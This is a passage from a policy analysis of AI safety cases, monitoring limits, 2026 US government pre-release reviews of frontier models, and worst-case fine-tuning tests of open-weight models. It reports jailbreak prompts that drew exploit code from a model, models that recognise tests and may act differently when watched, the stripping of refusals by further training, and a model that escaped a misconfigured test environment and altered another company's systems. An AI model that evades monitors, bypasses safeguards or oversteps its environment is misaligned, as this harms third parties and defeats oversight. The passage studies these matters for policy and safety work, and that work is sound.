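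The reviewers questioned how long this conclusion could last. Google DeepMind tests its models at intervals, and if one stays below an alert threshold, the company assumes that models developed before the next round of tests are also below the dangerous level. But situational awareness also makes a model more useful, so the company is trying to improve an ability that the case depends on the model lacking. The reviewers want such a case to state what observed behaviour would invalidate it. They also could not tell whether the case covered only the model or also its tools and long-term memory, so it is unclear whether adding a tool should reopen the review.

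This criticism deserves some caution because the reviewers had little contact with the company's staff and applied the standards of a deployment decision, although it was unclear whether the company had used the case for one. Still, the work involved is a problem for anyone who wants to keep a case up to date. Six people spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or roughly four person-months in total, and completed only one round of comments, while a laboratory could release another model in those three months.

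*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) attributes some of the trouble to AI researchers, who have mostly treated a safety case as something to finish before release, whereas safety engineers in other fields continue to evaluate a system throughout its life. But one of those engineers complained in 2008 about "shelf-ware", meaning safety cases that nobody uses after approval.

A safety case is easier to maintain if the system can check some of the case's assumptions while it runs. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* describes SMIRK, an automotive system whose safety case includes a monitor for inputs unlike those the system was designed to handle. The monitor protects against one known weakness. A safety case covering everything a general-purpose model might do would need many more such checks, and nobody yet knows how to build some of them.

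It is also uncertain how much safety cases help. Buhl and colleagues report that most practitioners consider them effective, but there is little direct evidence, partly because accidents that did not happen are hard to study. A structured argument does at least make it easier to see which conclusions to reconsider when a piece of evidence turns out to be wrong.

### Why monitoring is difficult

Continuous authorizations, device change plans and safety cases all need reliable information from systems in use. In 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, held three workshops with more than 250 participants to find out what makes this information difficult to get. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-4) combines the workshop results with a review of 87 papers. The report collects practitioners' opinions and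 does not test any monitoring methods, so it is better as a list of problems than as a guide to which ones matter most.

To tell when a system has got worse, its owner needs a baseline level of performance, a threshold for action and correct answers to compare with, but those answers often arrive late or not at all. A depot might discover that the assistant chose the wrong part only when a mechanic tries to fit it. If the mechanics mostly order whatever the assistant suggests, small errors may never show up in the records.

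The records can also be hard to use. A system that runs on several machines may leave part of its log on each, and combining the parts takes work. Logs of what users typed may be the best evidence of misuse, but they can contain personal or confidential information that a company cannot legally pass on. Human reviewers cannot read everything a busy system produces, and some organisations avoid monitoring because of the cost.

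Researchers have found that some models detect when someone is testing them, so these models may behave differently in ordinary use. If they do, a good score from a monitor that the model recognises is weak evidence of how it normally behaves.

Workshop participants also disagreed about, or had no answer to, basic questions such as who should do the monitoring, who must fix a problem once somebody finds it, and what should trigger a new evaluation. A good authorization or change plan can settle these for one system by naming the people responsible and the thresholds. For a model that many unrelated organisations use, there may be nobody with the authority to settle them for everyone.

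### Copies outside the developer's control

An agency that runs its own copy of an open-weight model can use all three approaches. The depot could get its software from a factory with a continuous authorization, write a change plan for replacing the weights, and keep a safety case for the assistant's one job. It knows which file is installed and can collect corrections from its mechanics, and the authorizing official can order it to stop using the model. The developer does not need to be involved, though the depot may never learn some details of how the model was trained. The safety case can also be fairly short, because the depot has to show only that a wrong recommendation will not do much damage in its workshop and does not have to assess whether the same model could help a stranger attack a power station.

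A developer faces that broader question for every copy. Somebody who downloads weights from a public website may have accepted a licence, but usually does not have to report anything. Navy crews also run software that others built, but a ship that uses the Forge's software has agreed to send results back and belongs to the same Department as the Forge. Hospitals run devices that they bought, but the manufacturer prepares the authorized updates, and a company that alters a device and sells it generally takes on a manufacturer's duties itself.

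Nothing like a continuous authorization is possible for the published copies. The developer can monitor its own network and record how it produced the weights, but its dashboard would not show the logins, patches or filters on a downloader's machine, and revoking the approval would not stop people from using the copies. One participant in NIST's workshops described open-weight models as "harder to monitor and impossible to retract".

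A change plan would still be useful for the developer's own work. The developer could promise that its next version will meet certain standards before release, and publish its test protocol so that careful users can apply it to their derivatives. But the plan would not bind anyone else. In the intensive-care example, this would be like letting every hospital retrain the alarm, pass it on and keep the test results to itself.

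Whether a safety case still holds once the weights have been copied depends on its argument. Clymer and colleagues describe four kinds. The argument that the developer's controls prevent harm explicitly assumes that the weights are secure. Another argument is that the model behaves well even though it could do harm, but a downloader can train the good behaviour away. A developer might also rely on the judgment of a trustworthy AI adviser, if one ever exists, but the adviser could not vouch for modified versions it had not examined.

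The remaining argument is that the model is incapable of causing a catastrophe, even without restrictions and after further training for that purpose. A developer can make this argument for published weights, but cannot count on watching for new capabilities and withdrawing the model if they appear. It therefore has to predict what other people will be able to do with the model and leave a wide margin for error. Clymer and colleagues consider the argument strong for models with limited capabilities. They doubt that it will work for much more capable models, because a system that could do half of all intellectual work would probably have some dangerous abilities. Developers of open-weight models may lose their best safety argument as the models improve.

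The limit on further training in Buhl and colleagues' example would also be hard to enforce. The provider of a hosted model can track how much further training it has done and prepare a new safety case before it reaches the limit. Once the weights are public, a stranger could train the model past the limit without telling the developer, who would not know that the safety case had expired. Developers, hosts and users could agree on other events that should reopen a review, but they would need a way to tell each other when one occurs.

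If a developer finds that its published safety case was wrong, it can still correct the document, warn users and postpone its next release. The warning is most useful to organisations that monitor their own copies. A depot using the model, for example, could stop the same day if somebody there reads the developer's announcements.

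## US government review of frontier models before release in 2026

A developer that hosts its own model can switch it off after release. In June 2026, the US government used export law to make Anthropic do this three days after a release. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of its new model to a small group of customers. Both companies kept their weights private. In August, officials wrote a standing procedure for such reviews that left out open-weight models.

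### The testing agreements of May 2026

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, does most of the government's testing of frontier models, meaning the most capable models at a given time. On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test their models before and after release. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with CAISI since 2024, and their agreements now have updated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

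Developers often give CAISI a version of the model with weaker safeguards or none. A refusal shows only that the model would not answer one request in one form, and the testers want to know what it could do for somebody who got past the refusals. Specialists from other agencies take part, and some of the work can happen in classified settings.

The agreements gave officials evidence but no power to refuse a release. CAISI had the assessor's role from the payroll example, but there was no authorizing official. In June, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the White House issued a directive that curbed the unit, although CAISI went on testing models that month.

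### The executive order of June 2

In April, Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was very good at finding flaws in software, and strictly limited access to it. The warning sped up the administration's work on AI security, according to The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. President Trump's June 2 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave officials 60 days to build two things.

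One was a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The other was a voluntary framework for the companies that develop such models.

A company that has nearly finished a model unusually good at breaking into computers can ask the government whether the model is above the threshold. If it is, the company can give officials access for up to 30 days, under agreed rules on secrecy and theft, before anyone else outside the company gets the model. The company and the government then choose "trusted partners", perhaps a bank or a power company, which get the model before the public so that they can repair their own systems before attackers have a similar tool. Under the order, the 30 days come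 before the partners' access, so the whole process could take considerably longer than 30 days, although news reports often described that period as the wait before public release.

Keeping the benchmark secret makes it harder to train a model for it and gives attackers no hints. But developers cannot easily check where the threshold lies, and outsiders cannot judge whether it is in the right place. The threshold also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help somebody make a dangerous biological virus but was mediocre at hacking would fall below it.

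Under a clause in Trump's order, nothing in the section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory licence, clearance or permit for developing or publishing a model. The clause applies only to that section, and the order elsewhere leaves agencies' existing legal powers unchanged, so it does not rule out the government blocking a release. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

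### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of partners who defend computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), testers from the company, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private firms had already spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards without finding a "universal jailbreak", a trick that gets round the safeguards for a wide range of harmful tasks.

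On the afternoon of June 12, the government sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to stop every foreign national from using either model, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. A US official confirmed that the letter came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everybody.

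The legal instrument was an export control. Under US rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national can count as an export even if that person is in the United States, and the Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter. Lawyers had seen these rules applied to chips and technical data. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes applying them to users of a hosted model as an escalation, and advises AI companies to consider whether they need controls to check nationality.

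Anthropic disputed the evidence. The letter gave no details, and officials had at first described the problem to the company only verbally. The evidence came from researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's main backers, who had found prompts that led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, all found the same flaws when given the same tasks. It also reports that every model the company tested could write the same exploit code, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

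This is an argument about marginal risk. If an attacker can get the same help from a weaker model, withdrawing Fable 5 removes very little danger. Alex Stamos, a Stanford security expert and former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and reached the same conclusion, according to an Associated Press story carried by WPXI. But most of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which wanted its models back, and its account changed a little. On June 12 it described a few minor, known flaws, and it mentioned the exploit code only later. The comparison also covers only the tasks in Amazon's report, so it does not show what else someone might have got out of Fable 5 with the same technique. That may have worried officials, but they did not explain their reasons in their letter.

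Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected US organisations on June 26. His letter cited "significant progress" in the talks, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. The department lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks requests that show signs of misuse. According to Anthropic, the classifier stops Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests than before.

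CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both sets were extraordinarily strong. If that summary is fair, the old safeguards were probably not weak enough to justify withdrawing the model from all users.

The government gained security commitments from the dispute. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that Commerce dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic promised officials early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for government tests. These promises cover the period after release as well as the review before it.

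Anthropic also proposed a common scale for jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Reviewers would score how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort an attacker would need, and how easily someone could find the technique. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's discovery would score low on at least the first two. A scale like this could trigger a re-review if developers and officials agreed on the score that would require action. In June they had no such agreement, and they argued about how serious the problem was while the models were offline.

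### The limited release of GPT-5.6 Sol

While Fable 5 was unavailable, OpenAI was preparing GPT-5.6, a family of three models of which Sol is the most capable. OpenAI says in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it showed the government the models' capabilities and its release plans in advance. At the government's request, it began on June 26 with a preview for a small group of partners, who numbered about 20 according to The Stack's *OpenAI releases our strongest model yet*, which cites Bloomberg.

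Accounts differ on how much say officials had in choosing the partners. OpenAI wrote only that it had told the government which partners were taking part, but The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that officials approved access customer by customer. A remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggests that officials had real influence. In a Reuters story carried by TechCentral, he said he did not object to extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

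In OpenAI's own tests, Sol found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not assemble a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI therefore placed the model below the "critical" level for cyber risk in its internal rules. It still saw reasons for a phased release, because no test can cover every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools.

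The Commerce Department approved the wider release after further government testing, according to Politis' *OpenAI to Launch GPT-5.6 on Thursday After US-Requested Delay*. OpenAI opened the models to the public on July 9, thirteen days after the preview began. The delay disrupted most users much less than the Fable 5 episode had, because they had not yet built anything on the new models.

This worked as an unwritten release gate. Officials had evidence, a decision to make and, apparently, a say over when the public got the models. They had no published standard for refusing a release, and the framework required by the June order did not exist yet. OpenAI could in theory have ignored the request, but it probably felt pressure to comply because the same administration had just taken a competitor's models off the market. The company agreed to the arrangement as a short-term step but said it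 should not become the long-term default, partly because it also kept the tools from people who defend computer systems.

### Powers over a hosted model and over published weights

The Commerce Department wrote only to Anthropic, which could cut off every Fable 5 user because all requests went through servers run by Anthropic or its cloud partners. Central hosting also made the repair possible. Anthropic put a new classifier in front of the model and sent blocked requests to Opus 4.8. It also required customer data to be stored for 30 days, which lets it study attempted jailbreaks. OpenAI can pause an answer from Sol partway through while a larger model reviews the conversation, and can look for suspicious patterns across an account.

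All of these measures run on the provider's side. If Anthropic had published the weights of Fable 5 on June 9, the letter three days later could only have stopped further downloads from sites that cooperated.

Export law does little to control weights that are already public. The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations generally do not apply to unclassified technology and software that the owner has published for anyone to use and share, with exceptions such as some encryption software. In January 2025, the department issued a rule to control the weights of the most powerful closed models, but it exempted open-weight models. The Trump administration abandoned that rule in May 2025. Officials could change the regulations, but a new rule would have little practical effect on people abroad who already had the weights.

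The legal position before publication is less clear. Weights on a company's own server are not yet public, so a letter that arrived in time might stop a planned upload. It would probably also lead to free-speech lawsuits, as the controls on encryption code did in the 1990s. The US government had to use a power designed for exports, whereas the EU AI Act contains an express power to have a model withdrawn.

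Developers also cannot easily predict when the government might use export law in this way again. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), senators asked the administration to explain within 30 days the process and standards it uses to decide whether to restrict a model's release, export, customers or continued deployment. They were willing to accept a classified annex.

### The August framework

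Officials completed the voluntary framework by August 1 and presented it to selected companies at the White House on August 4. They decided not to publish it, so its contents are known mainly from people who attended or heard about the meetings. According to Axios' *Scoop*, the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. It excludes open models and includes a clause that nothing in it should be read as restricting them after release.

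The June order refers to "AI models" in general, without that distinction, and lets the NSA director set the cyber threshold. A model could therefore exceed the threshold and still fall outside the framework because its developer plans to publish the weights.

The arrangements for closed models sound fairly careful. During the review, the models stay in high-security environments, only some employees have access, and detailed logs record who uses them. Officials from several parts of the administration take part, and they encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the release version. This reduces the risk that training after the tests changes the model, but a company a few weeks from launch may be reluctant to make large changes if the results are bad.

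The secrecy has annoyed people who otherwise disagree about AI policy. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), more than 25 organisations from the left and the right asked Trump to publish the framework, while accepting that there might be good reasons to withhold parts of it. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told the Daily Signal that he could see reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the programme works (Mitchell, *SCOOP*, 2026).

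To plan a release, a company needs to know who will review its model, how long the review may take and what happens if the result is bad, but it does not need the test questions. Stan (2026) points out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that smaller and open-source developers were mostly not invited to the preview. A document that the developers of open-weight models cannot read may therefore have exempted them.

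### Should open-weight models be exempt?

One argument for the exemption is that open models are useful and a review would discourage them. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said in August that the administration wanted to support American open-source AI and warned that a regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours. Nvidia and the new Little Tech Association had campaigned for open models that summer, while some officials were discussing restrictions on Chinese ones. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) agrees with them that a ban would be a terrible idea, but argues that this is no reason to skip a safety test, since companies that publish weights and companies that host models both create foreseeable risks.

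The two positions match their holders' commercial interests, though either could still be right. Nvidia sells chips to the many companies that run open models. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for mandatory government reviews of both open and closed ones.

A more practical argument is that the framework cannot reach foreign laboratories. It depends on companies wanting good relations with Washington, from which Chinese developers have little to gain. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios, in *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, that it was never going to be the right tool for Moonshot's Kimi K3 or Alibaba's Qwen. If the framework covered open weights, American developers might wait for a review while their Chinese competitors published. However, Z.ai and Moonshot have each delayed releasing the weights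 of a recent model. Chinese open-weight models accounted for 41% of Hugging Face downloads in the year to February 2026, against 36.5% for American ones, according to the Manhattan Institute.

This is probably the best reason for the exemption, but critics think the exemption helps the wrong companies. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution pointed out that the best open models and the best Chinese models are largely the same. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, expects that the exemption could help Chinese open-source companies.

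MacCarthy would make compliance with safety reviews a condition for selling or offering any model in the United States. He argues that most people get open weights from a platform such as Hugging Face, or run them on the servers of Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and that a US ban can reach those companies. The requirement would also give the United States leverage in its AI safety talks with China. His plan would need a law making the reviews mandatory, because the June order rules out compulsory licensing under the framework. Even then, the law would mostly affect law-abiding businesses. People who already had a copy of a banned model, or who downloaded one from a foreign site, could keep using it.

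The administration has considered narrower measures against Chinese models. One would let American companies host the models only if the companies guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. Another would put the developers on the Entity List, which restricts American companies' dealings with listed firms. A third would be an official advisory against using the models. These measures would influence American businesses, but only after a model's release, and nobody would have tested it first.

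Some people consider tests of open models pointless because users can strip out the safeguards, sometimes in a few minutes. MacCarthy answers that people can also remove a closed model's safeguards through further training or through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. This comparison is weaker than it looks because a provider that offers further training on its own servers can inspect the data and refuse the job, and a distilled copy is often less capable than the original.

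Reviewers do not have to test an open-weight model's safeguards, because users can remove them. CAISI already tests models with their safeguards reduced or removed, which is the version that matters for an open-weight model. Removing the safeguards makes little difference if the model can do little harm without them, but if it can do a lot of harm, reviewers need to find out before the weights are public.

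The main argument against the exemption is that it covers the releases that are hardest to reverse. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 is a closed model. During a cybersecurity test, in an environment that an outside testing company had misconfigured, it reached the internet and altered another company's internal systems. Meta disclosed this on August 5 and, according to MacCarthy, planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. If Axios' account of the framework is correct, version 1.1 could qualify for review but version 1.2 could not, even though Meta could not withdraw 1.2 after publishing its weights.

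The exemption might also tempt a developer to publish weights to avoid a review. This effect is probably small, because the framework is voluntary and a company that publishes its best model gives away something it could sell.

Supporters of the exemption could reply that open models still lag some months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities. By the time an open model has a dangerous ability, officials should have seen it in a closed model, and the trusted partners should have had that time to repair their systems. This argument is reasonable while the lag lasts but weakens as the lag shrinks, and by July some Chinese open models already rivalled leading American ones. It also assumes that defenders can fix vulnerabilities in time, which is more plausible for a flaw in a browser than for old equipment in a rural hospital.

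Officials told companies at the August meeting that they were considering whether to add open-weight models to the framework, according to Mitchell. As of early December, officials did not appear to have added them.

### A trade for scheduled open releases

The Manhattan Institute has proposed a way to get more American open models and have them reviewed. The leading laboratories want an antitrust safe harbour, which would protect them from competition law when they cooperate on security threats and on stopping Chinese firms from distilling their models. Under the proposal, a laboratory that uses this protection would have to publish capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule, once each has passed an independent risk evaluation.

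The schedule matters because American open releases are irregular, so businesses cannot plan around them and often choose Chinese models instead. The models would have to be good enough to compete with the Chinese ones, be safe enough to publish, and not give away the laboratory's valuable secrets. The institute admits that few models would meet all three conditions, but thinks some would.

Its proposal would place a gate at the point the August framework leaves open. Evaluators might also find this review easier than reviewing a new model, because a laboratory could offer an older one whose abilities others have already matched. The marginal risk would then be fairly small and easier to measure.

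A fixed schedule could put pressure on the evaluators, though. If a laboratory must publicly release a model by a certain month to keep its safe harbour, everyone involved has a reason to hope the model passes. The law would need to let a laboratory keep the safe harbour when an evaluator rejects its model. It would also not affect companies that publish weights without seeking the safe harbour, including Chinese ones.

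### The September accord and its deadlines

On September 29, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which the White House now lists under SpaceX, signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The accord has no legal force, but Trump called its standards "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

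Each company promised four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from getting into computer systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an external auditor or evaluator that checks them independently
- an independent committee of the board that receives the results and makes sure that somebody fixes the problems.

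The June order called for government officials to examine the models, whereas under the accord the companies examine themselves with the help of an auditor they hire. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes this as a move in the other direction. The accord does not replace the framework, so the two can operate side by side.

The accord reaches further than the August framework in one respect. The text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) applies to every company "training and deploying frontier models" and makes no exception for open models. Nvidia, a leading American developer of open-weight models, and Meta, which has also published weights, have therefore promised controls and audits for models that the framework would not cover. For those models,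 the promise is most useful during training, before the weights leave the company.

Officials met the signatories on December 3 to set dates. By December 31, 2026, each company should have an internal team and an external auditor, and should announce how it will put its controls in place. By January 31, 2027, it should have minimum internal standards, and it will aim to have its board committee meet to review compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The auditors will start work a month before the standards are due. They may be able to help write the standards, but an auditor is in a stronger position when someone else has already set them.

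A company that misses a deadline faces no stated penalty. Trump set up a task force on October 4 under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, but nothing released by then gave it a role in enforcing the accord, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*. Its report is due after 120 days, around the start of February 2027. The task force will also consider whether the law should require laboratories to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass their safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Such a requirement would give officials regular information about hosted models after release, but much less about copies of open weights.

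## How OpenAI and Thinking Machines tested open-weight models before release

Because the August framework excludes open-weight models, the decision to publish one still rests largely with its developer. Two American companies have explained how they made that decision, OpenAI for gpt-oss in August 2025 and Thinking Machines for Inkling in July 2026. Both altered their models to find out what a hostile user might get from them, then compared the results with models that anyone could already download. That comparison works fairly well for a single release but much less well for a long series of releases.

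### The worst-case test as a release gate

Developers of open-weight models used to estimate harm mainly by counting how often a model refused dangerous requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) object in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that this measures only the released version, which a determined attacker will modify.

In a worst-case test, the developer imitates an attacker by removing the safeguards from a private copy of the model and training it further in a dangerous subject, then measures how capable the copy has become. CAISI also tests models without their safeguards, but the extra training can show what a model could learn as well as what it already knows. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), developers should treat such a test as necessary before they publish weights, because they have to consider the many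 versions other people might make.

The test can serve as a release gate if the developer runs it before the weights go online and is willing to cancel the release. The developer also needs a standard for judging the score. This can be a fixed level of danger that no published model may reach, or the marginal risk of the release, and OpenAI used both.

### The attacker OpenAI had in mind

OpenAI released gpt-oss in two sizes on August 5, 2025, after postponing it in July for more safety testing. Wallace and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, ran a worst-case test on a nearly finished copy of the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, concentrating on biology and cybersecurity. Under its internal rules, OpenAI also tracks whether a model could speed up AI research, but the researchers left this out of the test because they thought gpt-oss was far from a dangerous level and further training was unlikely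 to change that.

OpenAI calls a model's capability "High" if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route. In biology, this means giving a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, beyond what the novice could get elsewhere. OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT agent, one of its hosted products, as High in biology.

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, good training infrastructure, access to specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. The test was demanding in most respects because OpenAI's own staff played the attacker, using the company's best internal training methods.

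Money may not separate such an attacker from a developer. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training the larger model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 processors. At an assumed two dollars an hour, that would cost about $4.2 million, also a budget in the millions. The figure leaves out staff, data and failed experiments, which are probably the greater obstacle.

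The researchers compared the altered model with o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below High, and ran o3 without its refusals in the biology tests. They also compared the altered model with three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. This second comparison tested whether gpt-oss could do more harm than those three models, a separate question from whether it could do harm at all.

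### Results in biology and cybersecurity

OpenAI first cut the model's refusal rate on unsafe requests to nearly zero without making it noticeably less capable, then trained it further in biology. The table shows its scores in per cent on four internal benchmarks. The expert scores come from OpenAI. Most of the other figures come from Papernotes' *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, an apparently machine-written summary of the study, so their decimals may be unreliable.

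| Benchmark | gpt-oss as released | After further training | Best other open model | o3 | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge: practical know-how, multiple choice | 68.0 | 75.7 | 74.6 (Kimi K2) | 76.9 | 80 |
| Free Response: long answers about biological threats | 0.0 | 71.5 | 76.8 (Qwen3 Thinking) | 72.0 | about 20 |
| ProtocolQA: mistakes in published lab procedures | 26.5 | 28.2 | 23.8 (DeepSeek R1-0528) | 39.2 | 54 |
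| TroubleshootingBench: mistakes in unpublished lab procedures | 23.0 | 25.7 | 18.4 (DeepSeek R1-0528) | 32.2 | 36.4 |

The jump on Free Response shows why refusal rates are poor evidence of what an open-weight model can do. The released version scored zero because it declined to answer. Removing the refusals was enough to raise the score to 62.5, so the model already had the knowledge. Scores on the two benchmarks about laboratory mistakes barely changed, and the altered model stayed well below both o3 and the experts on them.

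Sources disagree on whether the altered gpt-oss beat o3 on the Tacit Knowledge benchmark. The text of Wallace and colleagues' study puts it one point ahead, but OpenAI lists o3 as the best model on that benchmark, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) puts gpt-oss 1.2 points behind, which matches the study's table. The discrepancy makes little difference to the conclusion, because some of the benchmarks have margins of error several points wide. TroubleshootingBench also has only 52 questions, so one question is worth almost two points.

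SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, ran four more tests. According to the summary, the altered gpt-oss scored higher than o3 on knowledge of dangerous pathogens (53.6 to 49.0) and molecular biology (48.8 to 47.5), but lower on questions that only a few specialists can answer (47.9 to 54.8). OpenAI reports that o3 also scored highest on solving problems in a virology laboratory. On average, the altered gpt-oss and o3 scored about the same, and gpt-oss scored roughly three to five points higher than DeepSeek's model with web access.

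Further training helped much less in cybersecurity. On hacking challenges written for professionals, the altered model scored three points below o3, and its improvement over the original was within the margin of error. Without help, every model scored zero on five simulated networks where it had to plan and carry out a whole attack.

The model had never refused the hacking tasks, so removing its refusals gained nothing. It failed mostly because it managed its time badly, mishandled its tools and gave up on promising approaches too soon. The researchers tried several other ways to raise the scores, and none added more than four points.

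### How the results led to release

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either field, even after the further training. OpenAI also concluded that the release would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology, because another open model already came close on most tests. Wallace and colleagues thought that gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability, and wrote that their results "contributed to" the decision to release it.

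At first, OpenAI mainly used DeepSeek's model as the measure of what was already available. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out partway through the review, and the company added them to the comparison, which was reasonable because attackers could download them too. Adding them made gpt-oss look less novel than it had a few weeks earlier, although gpt-oss itself had not changed.

OpenAI asked SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to comment on its methods. They made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent. One change replaced a flawed version of ProtocolQA that had made models look better than they were.

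The reviewers gave useful advice on the evidence, but only OpenAI could refuse the release. METR (2025) explains that it did not assess the merits of publishing the weights, and that its recommendations had to be ones OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account, although it says it did not change its conclusions.

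METR's main complaint was about OpenAI's thresholds for High capability in biology and chemistry. OpenAI told METR that it had set them internally before the tests, but did not share them or explain how it had chosen them. It described the final judgment as a "holistic process". ProtocolQA seemed especially important to METR because o3 had already beaten the experts on the other three biology tests that OpenAI used at the time. Another recommendation was to drop ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it covered real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it because it measured something the other tests missed. The final judgment may therefore have depended heavily on ProtocolQA's 108 questions about laboratory procedures, but outsiders could not check how much.

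The scores in OpenAI's study are now out of date. In April 2026, less than a year after every model in the study had failed to complete a simulated attack, Anthropic reported that its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws and written working exploits without human guidance. But the study gave other developers a procedure to copy and a published example of a company using it to test its own model.

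Few other developers did so at first. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel note in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable evaluations. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026, using four criteria for evaluations suited to the particular risks of open weights. Only one family met all four, and most met none. Some developers may have run tests they did not publish, but outsiders cannot count on that.

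### Thinking Machines and Inkling

Thinking Machines released its first model, Inkling, after that period, on July 15, 2026, and a smaller version, Inkling-Small, on July 30. The company is led by Mira Murati, who was at OpenAI in 2019 when it withheld the full version of GPT-2 over fears of misuse. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) suggests that she may take a similar case-by-case approach now, so later models may not all be open, even though Inkling is.

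Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes three kinds of testing. Company staff tested the models' knowledge of hacking and of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and whether the models could apply it. They also tried direct requests for harmful content and tasks in which the models could use tools. Inkling accepts text, images and sound, so the staff paired harmful prompts with harmless lookalikes in all three forms and in 17 languages. Both models performed much like other open-weight models.

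Four outside organisations also had early access to Inkling:

- Scale AI looked for general misuse and breaches of the company's rules for the model.
- Handshake AI studied conversations with vulnerable users, including ones about suicide and eating disorders.
- FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in hacking and the four kinds of weapons.
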